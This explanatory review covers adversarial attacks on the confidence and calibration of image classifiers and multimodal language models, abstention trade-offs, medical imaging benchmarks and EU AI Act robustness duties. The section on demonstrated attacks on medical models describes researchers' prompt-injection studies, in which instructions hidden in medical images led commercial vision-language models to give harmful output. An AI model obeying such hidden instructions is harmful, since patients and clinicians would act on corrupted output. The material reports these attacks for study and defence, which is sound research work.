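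Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, tested CLIP against three strong attacks with a perturbation budget of 1/255. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of CLIP's predictions. On most of 16 datasets, the attacks lowered both accuracy and entropy, so CLIP was more certain about the altered images than about the originals. A rule that withholds uncertain predictions would therefore be more likely to keep predictions on the altered images.

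Ordinary image classifiers can fail in the same way. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* that, under a PGD attack, CIFAR-10 classifiers without adversarial training were on average more confident when wrong than when right.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In the earlier example, CLIP chooses between three rooms and is 84% confident in "a kitchen". Its answer stays the same as long as "a kitchen" has the highest confidence, so an attacker could in principle lower that confidence to just over 33% or raise it to almost 100%. Accuracy would not change, so a test of robust accuracy would not detect the attack.

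Galil and El-Yaniv described such an attack on image classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021). Obadinma, Zhu and Guo compared four versions in *Calibration Attacks* (2024), using the gradient-free Square Attack in their main experiments. The table gives the ECE in percent on CIFAR-100 for a convolutional network with 88% accuracy and a vision transformer with 94%.

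| Attack | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Lower every confidence | 54.0 | 57.2 |
| Raise every confidence | 12.4 | 4.3 |
| Move confidences to random values | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Lower it when right, raise it when wrong | 60.6 | 61.6 |

Raising every confidence does little harm to the ECE because these classifiers are usually right. The attack in the last row is the most damaging in theory. With accuracy *q* and *K* classes, the worst case gives every wrong answer a confidence of 1 and every right answer a confidence of 1/*K*, so

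$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\max} = (1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

The figure for the ResNet-50 is 99%. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. Their loss function probably contributes too, since it only closes the gap between the top two classes, which can tie at 50% each.

The attacks need few queries. For the last row, the median per image was about 42 for the ResNet-50 and 63 for the transformer. Temperature scaling gave no protection. It lowered the ECE on clean images to 3.4% for the ResNet-50, but the same attack then raised it to 64.3%. The attacks are hard to detect. One detector of altered images had an AUROC of 90% against ordinary Square Attack, but only 54 to 64% against the versions aimed at confidence.

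With access to gradients, small changes are enough. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, look for the change γ that solves

$$\max_{\|\gamma\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\gamma),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\gamma)=F(x)$$

where *f* gives the class probabilities, *F* the top class and *y* the true class. The attack takes probability away from the true class without changing the answer. This lowers confidence in right answers and tends to raise it in wrong ones. At 2/255, it raised the ECE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 3.7% to 47.2%.

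### What happens to abstention in VQA models

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked the confidence of four open multimodal language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using questions from GQA, VQA v2 and POPE. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, but every token of the answer had to stay the same.

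The seven confidence scores tested included token probabilities and probes, which are small networks that predict from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. On clean images, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 72% and 83%, depending on the model and dataset. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the median fell to 9% or less in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones.

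A real attacker may not know which answers are right, but can use the model's own confidence as a substitute. Khanmohammadi and colleagues lowered confidence where it had been high and raised it where it had been low. For the two scores they tested this way, the AUROC fell to between 26% and 46%. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 78% gives 22%, so this is about what one would expect. A more informative confidence score is therefore more useful to this attacker.

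Attacks can severely impair abstention. A threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images accepted up to 85% of the previously rejected wrong answers under attack. For InternVL3.5-2B on POPE, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74% to 18%. Half of the answers in the test were wrong by design, which makes these accuracies lower than they would be in normal use. Even after correcting for each model's natural error rate, the attacked system was less accurate than one that never abstains.

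Khanmohammadi and colleagues found no good remedy. Probes that resisted the attack better were also less informative about which answers were right. A separate model that checked the answers worked when the attacker had no access to it, did worse when the attacker could query it, and failed completely when the attacker had its gradients.

The study shows that large-scale pretraining on images and text does not prevent these attacks. It includes no task-specific model, so it cannot show whether pretraining makes them easier or harder. Its main results also exclude confidence stated in words. For text-only models, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks raised the ECE of GPT-4's stated confidence in most cases.

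### Adversarially trained image classifiers

Adversarial training seems to make image classifiers less overconfident. Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary versions of the same architectures. The adversarially trained ones consistently had lower average confidence when they were wrong, even on clean images. However, they were generally less confident about everything, which also lowers their confidence when wrong. Grabinski and colleagues note that the adversarially trained classifiers were not always better calibrated on clean images.

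The paper's ECE figures are hard to use. It reports a mean of 67% for the ordinary classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and 19% for the adversarially trained ones. Most of the ordinary classifiers are about 95% accurate, and an overconfident classifier's ECE can't exceed its error rate, so 67% cannot be an ECE in the usual sense.

Emde and colleagues give a clearer comparison. The table shows the ECE in percent, computed with equal numbers of answers per bin. The attacked columns show the ECE under the most harmful of four attacks that leave the answer unchanged.

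| Classifier and budget | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.1 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 2/255 | 3.7 | 47.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

Adversarial training made calibration worse on clean images but much more stable under attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier had such a large calibration error on clean images that it was worse calibrated than the standard classifier even under attack. An attack that only raised confidence lowered the ECE of the adversarially trained ImageNet classifier from 9.0% to 0.9%, so its error on clean images must have come mostly from underconfidence. This fits Grabinski and colleagues' finding, since a classifier can be poorly calibrated without being overconfident.

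Other studies have found similar results. Hesse and colleagues (2025) studied 326 ImageNet classifiers and found that calibration error tended to rise with adversarial training. Their paper shares the title *Beyond Accuracy* with the satellite study. Obadinma and colleagues tested three of the most robust published classifiers for CIFAR-100. The classifiers' ECEs were 14 to 19% on clean images and 21 to 25% under the strongest confidence attack, with accuracies of only 62 to 69%.

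Adversarial training helps abstention more clearly when the attacker wants wrong answers. For one architecture in Grabinski and colleagues' tests, the AUROC of an ordinary classifier's confidence fell from 90% on clean images to 9% under PGD, while an adversarially trained version scored 85% on clean images and 96% under PGD. But most of the adversarially trained classifiers had trained on PGD or similar attacks. Under Square Attack, which works differently, ordinary classifiers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, on average, as that of adversarially trained classifiers.

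### Training for robustness and calibration together

Some recent methods aim for both properties at once. *LiST* (2026) does so for neural networks in general, and Lu and colleagues' method, UCAT, does so for CLIP. UCAT turns the cosine similarity between an image and each class name into an amount of evidence for that class:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\left(\frac{\cos(u,t_k)+1}{0.07}\right)$$

Dividing each α<sub>k</sub> by their sum gives ordinary class probabilities. This discards the total, so an image with little evidence for any class can get the same probabilities as one with plenty. UCAT keeps the total by treating the α<sub>k</sub> as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. It fine-tunes with TeCoA's loss plus a penalty that keeps the attacked image's distribution close to the clean image's.

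After fine-tuning on a small version of ImageNet at 1/255, UCAT averaged 54.2% accuracy on clean images from 16 datasets and 30.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 43.8% and 28.7% for TeCoA. With fine-tuning on the full ImageNet, UCAT led TeCoA by about one point or less under attack. On satellite images under AutoAttack, UCAT scored 2.3% and TeCoA scored 11.4%.

Lu and colleagues also report that UCAT had a lower ECE under AutoAttack at 2/255 than the other fine-tuning methods, including TeCoA and FARE, though they show this only in a plot. UCAT's accuracy under that attack was about 21%, so lower confidence alone would reduce the ECE substantially. However, its uncertainty estimates also identified errors better, which lower confidence alone would not achieve.

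It is less clear whether adversarial fine-tuning without this penalty reduces CLIP's overconfidence, because Lu and colleagues plot uncertainty on clean and attacked images only for the original CLIP and UCAT. Their attacks are also all designed to change the model's answer, so the results don't show whether UCAT resists attacks on confidence alone.

### Guarantees

Emde and colleagues derive limits on how much any attack within a given budget can worsen calibration. They assume that, for each image, the classifier's answer stays the same under every permitted change and its confidence stays between a known lower bound *l* and upper bound *u*. Randomized smoothing can guarantee both with high statistical confidence. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, 100,000 in Emde and colleagues' work, then classifies them and combines the results.

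The worst possible Brier score then follows directly. An attacker can do no more than push every right answer's confidence down to *l* and every wrong answer's up to *u*:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right]$$

Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, and an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 60% and 90%. The attacker could lower confidence to 60% on the right answers and raise it to 90% on the wrong ones. This would raise the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.29. It would also raise the ECE from zero to 50%, because the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 40 points for the right answers and 90 for the wrong ones.

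In general, the worst ECE is harder to find, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out within a bin and the attacker can move answers between bins. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically, which gives only an approximate guarantee because the search may miss a worse case.

The limits are also loose except for very small changes. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the approximate worst-case ECE was 11% when the total change to the image was at most 0.05 and 49% when it was at most 0.5. The total change is the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, so a total of 0.5 is about 2.3/255 per pixel value if spread evenly. Training on attacks that target calibration lowered the 49% figure to about 42%, but similar training had little effect on ImageNet.

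These figures cover only images for which smoothing can guarantee the answer, and Emde and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Applying the method to a multimodal language model would first require a guarantee that the model's whole written answer stays the same.

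## What accuracy leaves out when a model is deployed

Two equally accurate models can do very different amounts of harm. Accuracy counts all errors equally and doesn't measure whether the model could have declined to answer. Two examples with invented numbers show how much this can matter.

### An invented example: declining to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 4 and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

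$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

so answering pays only if *p* is above 0.8.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and a skipped question scores 0, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.8. Models A and B would each get 800 of 1,000 questions right if they answered them all. Model A accurately reports a confidence of 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.65 on the other half. It therefore answers only the first half, gets 475 right and 25 wrong, and scores 475 − 100 = 375. Model B reports 0.95 on every question, so it answers them all and scores 800 − 800 = 0.

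Correcting B's confidence to 0.80 would lower its expected calibration error (ECE) from 15% to zero, but B would still earn nothing because its confidence would not separate safer answers from riskier ones.

The example assumes that abstaining carries no penalty. If each abstention lost 0.75 points, A's 500 abstentions would cancel its lead. In practice, abstentions can do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model.

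The example also depends on A's confidence staying accurate in use. If A got only 80% of its 0.95-confidence answers right, it would earn nothing either. The penalty for a wrong answer matters too. If it were 1 point instead of 4, both models would answer every question and earn 600 points.

### An invented example: how many inputs are attacked

An ordinary model is right on 80% of clean inputs and 0% of attacked ones. A hardened model is right on 75% and 50%. If attackers alter 100 of 1,100 inputs, the ordinary model gets 800 right and the hardened one gets 750 + 50 = 800. The hardened model is therefore right more often once attackers alter more than one input in eleven, or about 9%. In general, the break-even share is

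$$a = \frac{c_o - c_h}{(c_o - c_h) + (r_h - r_o)}$$

where *c* is clean accuracy, *r* is robust accuracy, and the subscripts stand for the ordinary and the hardened model.

This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the hardened model would be the better choice once about one input in a hundred was attacked. The calculation also assumes that attacks always defeat the ordinary model. If a weaker transfer attack left the ordinary model with 40% accuracy and the hardened one with 60%, the break-even share of attacked inputs would rise to one in five.

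*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-VL-4B to answer questions about medical images, with and without adversarial training. Without it, the model was right on 95.4% of clean images and 26.1% of images attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD). With it, accuracy was 92.8% on clean images and 82.3% on attacked ones. At these rates, the adversarially trained model is more accurate overall if more than 4.5% of inputs, or about one in 22, are attacked.

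The attack may have been weak. Qwen3-VL-4B kept 59.5% accuracy under it before any medical training, while stronger attacks have reduced other undefended models to nearly zero. Even if a stronger attack reduced the ordinary version to 0% and the hardened one to 50%, the break-even share would rise only to 5%. The share is low mainly because hardening lowered clean accuracy by less than three points.

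### Specialised and general models on medical images

*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) compared a task-specific network with three multimodal language models on wrist radiographs of 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. The network was 82% accurate, and its predicted risks roughly matched the observed fracture rates. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were 50 to 55% accurate, which is close to chance. Their stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini, for example, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

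The network had trained on other patients from the same dataset, whereas the language models got no examples and are now old. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested newer models on judging whether MRI and PET scans were correctly aligned, and the results were closer. The best general model, in a comparison that included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, reached 85.6%. ResNet-18, a small network trained for the task, matched or beat that score with every training set size except the smallest, which had 21 patients.

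Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, also tested whether diagnoses were stable. They gave four multimodal language models MRI scans from 90 patients, who each had one of two kinds of brain tumour, and allowed the answer "unsure". In one test they reversed the order of the slices, which leaves the medical evidence unchanged. In another they removed every slice that showed the tumour, so that "unsure" was the only sensible answer. The last two rows of the table show traditional classifiers trained for this task. All figures are percentages. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for contrast-enhanced T1 scans and the second is for T2 scans.

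| Model | Accuracy, T1 | Accuracy, T2 | Answer changed when slices reversed | Diagnosis given without tumour slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 63.3 | 11.1 / 21.1 | 58.9 / 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 52.2 | 5.6 / 14.4 | 26.7 / 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 45.6 | 7.8 / 16.7 | 31.1 / 1.1 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 63.6 | 47.8 | 23.9 / 48.9 | 76.1 / 27.8 |
| Support vector machine | 71.0 | 79.0 | | |
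| Random forest | 77.0 | 78.0 | | |

Gemini performs about as well as the classifiers on T1 scans but scores 15 points lower on T2 scans. Slice order doesn't affect the classifiers, but they need an expert to outline each tumour first.

Accuracy also doesn't show how often a model abstains. On T2 scans, GPT-5.4 is more accurate than MedGemma, but MedGemma answered "unsure" for 34% of patients and GPT-5.4 for 9%. When they gave a diagnosis, MedGemma was right 73% of the time and GPT-5.4 57%. With the payoffs of the first invented example, MedGemma would lose 21 points over the 90 patients and GPT-5.4 would lose 93. However, MedGemma changed its answer for almost half of the patients when the slices were reversed, so its abstentions can't be relied on.

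None of these three comparisons isolates image-text pretraining. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *FOCUS*, which covers ten datasets of retinal photographs and three tasks involving eye disease. They trained a simple classifier on top of each pretrained image encoder, leaving the encoder unchanged, and prompted the multimodal language models without further training. In this table, AUROC measures how well a model's scores separate diseased eyes from healthy ones, and ECE measures how far the predicted probability of disease is from its actual frequency. All figures are average percentages.

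| Type of model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General encoders, images alone | 80.3 | 82.8 | 20.9 |
| General encoders, images and text | 80.2 | 82.9 | 20.1 |
| Eye-specific encoders, images alone | 73.3 | 66.7 | 23.1 |
| Eye-specific encoders, images and text | 76.3 | 77.3 | 18.2 |
| General multimodal language models | 57.5 | 65.8 | 38.8 |
| Medical multimodal language models | 79.1 | 80.3 | 19.4 |

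Among general encoders, pretraining with text made almost no difference to any of the three measures. Among eye-specific encoders, those pretrained with text did better on all three, but these encoders also differ in their data and training methods. Medical training made a large difference to the language models. MedGemma-27B had an ECE of 19%, compared with 57% for Gemma-3-27B, a general model of the same size.

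Eye-specific encoders trained with text had the best calibration (lowest ECE) but were four points less accurate than the general encoders. Similarly, *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was notably well calibrated on neurological images, but GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro had stronger diagnostic results overall. Restrepo and colleagues also found that models with a higher AUROC tended to have larger differences in error rates between demographic groups, which average accuracy does not show.

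### Poor images and new hospitals

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, added blur, noise and typical scanner faults to medical images. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on the altered ones. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost only about 6 points, so it led on the altered images by roughly 44% to 31%. By the break-even formula, Gemini remains the more accurate choice unless more than about 56% of images are as degraded as the altered ones.

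A model should decline to interpret an image that nobody could read, but many don't. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma on brain scans, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Mild faults in the images lowered accuracy by 3 to 10% of its original value. When the faults were severe enough to make an image useless, the models detected the poor quality only 12 to 19% of the time on average.

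Calibration results from one hospital may not carry over to another. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked calibration methods for CLIP and its medical variants on one dataset, then on data from elsewhere. Across 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, and the first ranking never significantly predicted the second. A developer who picks the best method on local images therefore has little reason to expect it to be the best elsewhere.

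### Which diagnoses to accept

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight open models whether slices of brain MRI showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. On slices from glioma patients, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate at or below 5%, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold. With a 10% error limit, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24% of the slices, and none of the other models could answer more than 2.5%. Temperature scaling would not help, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

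The choice of test subjects can make a dangerous model look safe. On slices from healthy volunteers, InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target without abstaining, because it reported a tumour or other abnormality on only 4% of those slices. But on slices from patients, it missed 58% of the abnormalities.

Leading closed models can have the same problem. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 quiz cases. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, with 74% of its first answers right, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 53%. GPT-5 was right on 67%, with an AUROC of 72%. Asking Gemini each question 20 times and combining its stated confidence with how often its answers agreed raised its AUROC to 83%. These figures are imprecise because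 there were so few cases, but the repeated answers contained information that a single stated percentage left out.

### Apps for blind users

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and partially sighted people used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app's first descriptions of their photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, and it left 10.8% of the questions unanswered.

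The app thus had 89% coverage and a risk of about 25%. With the payoffs of the first invented example, it would score worse than an app that never answered. Those payoffs are far too harsh for a question about a shirt's colour, but perhaps too lenient for one about medicine. Answers that involved reading text or graphics were wrong 35% of the time, and the errors included wrong medication doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

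Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, an app with an older captioning model scored 1.96 out of 3 for accuracy, and its users were often sceptical. The newer app is better at describing photographs, but users who trust it more may check it less, and the remaining errors are hard to notice.

*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that participants often blamed minor errors on their own camera work or lighting because they could not tell a bad photo from a bad prediction. A warning about image quality would help them. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, recommends that assistants tell users when an image is too dark or blurred to answer from, and pass them to a human helper when the assistant cannot do a task. This setting is difficult for pretrained models,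 since image-text pretraining also helped least on VizWiz's questions from blind users.

### Demonstrated attacks on medical models

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) covers 594 attacks on the commercial models Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Reka Core and GPT-4o. All four were vulnerable. Instructions hidden in medical images, where people would not readily notice them, could make a model give harmful output, and the attacker did not need access to the model's parameters.

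This kind of attack works because the model reads text and follows instructions. The wrist-fracture network does neither, so hidden instructions would not work on it. But specialised networks are vulnerable to altered pixels. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* reviews work in which PGD and the fast gradient sign method drastically reduced the accuracy of classifiers for chest X-rays and CT scans.

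In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) tested both hidden instructions and altered pixels. They attacked MedGemma with full access to the model, and tried the altered images on other models, including proprietary ones. They used only 18 cases, too few to estimate success rates precisely.

These are all demonstrations by researchers, not incidents in which an attacker misled a system in clinical use. They show that such attacks can work, but not how often anyone attempts them, and the second invented example depends on that frequency. Similar failures can happen without an attacker. Haupt and colleagues note that marks already on a radiograph can act as unintended instructions. In *Aloe-Vision* (2026), misleading information substantially lowered the accuracy of most medical and general models tested, including some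 with high scores on standard benchmarks.

### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Where appropriate, security measures must address adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

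The article sets no minimum figures and does not mention calibration. It requires providers to declare accuracy but not robust accuracy, so they could apparently meet that duty with results on clean images alone. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An app that describes photographs for blind people would be covered only if it fell into one of the high-risk categories.

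The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to the harmonised standards and the Commission's guidelines still being in development. Until they are ready, providers have to judge for themselves what "appropriate" means. On its *Article 15* page, the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS offers an unofficial checklist that covers whether a provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and has tested it under difficult conditions.

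### What an evaluation should report

Someone who has to choose between two models needs at least five results for each, measured on the same data:

| Measure | What to state with it |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | The test data, the scoring rule and how abstentions count |
| Accuracy under distribution shift | What changed, such as the hospital, the camera or the wording |
| Robust accuracy | The attack, its number of steps, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows |
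| Calibration | The source of the confidence, the bins behind the ECE, and separate results for clean and shifted data |
| Coverage at fixed risk | The permitted error rate, and whether the threshold comes from separate data |

The harm done by errors and abstentions, and the likely share of attacked inputs, depend on where the model will be used, so the people who deploy it have to estimate them. They can then use the five results to repeat both calculations for their own case. A comparison between a pretrained and a task-specific model should also list every other difference between them, including size, architecture and training on the task itself. Otherwise a hospital might attribute to pretraining an advantage that came from training on a few thousand labelled X-rays.
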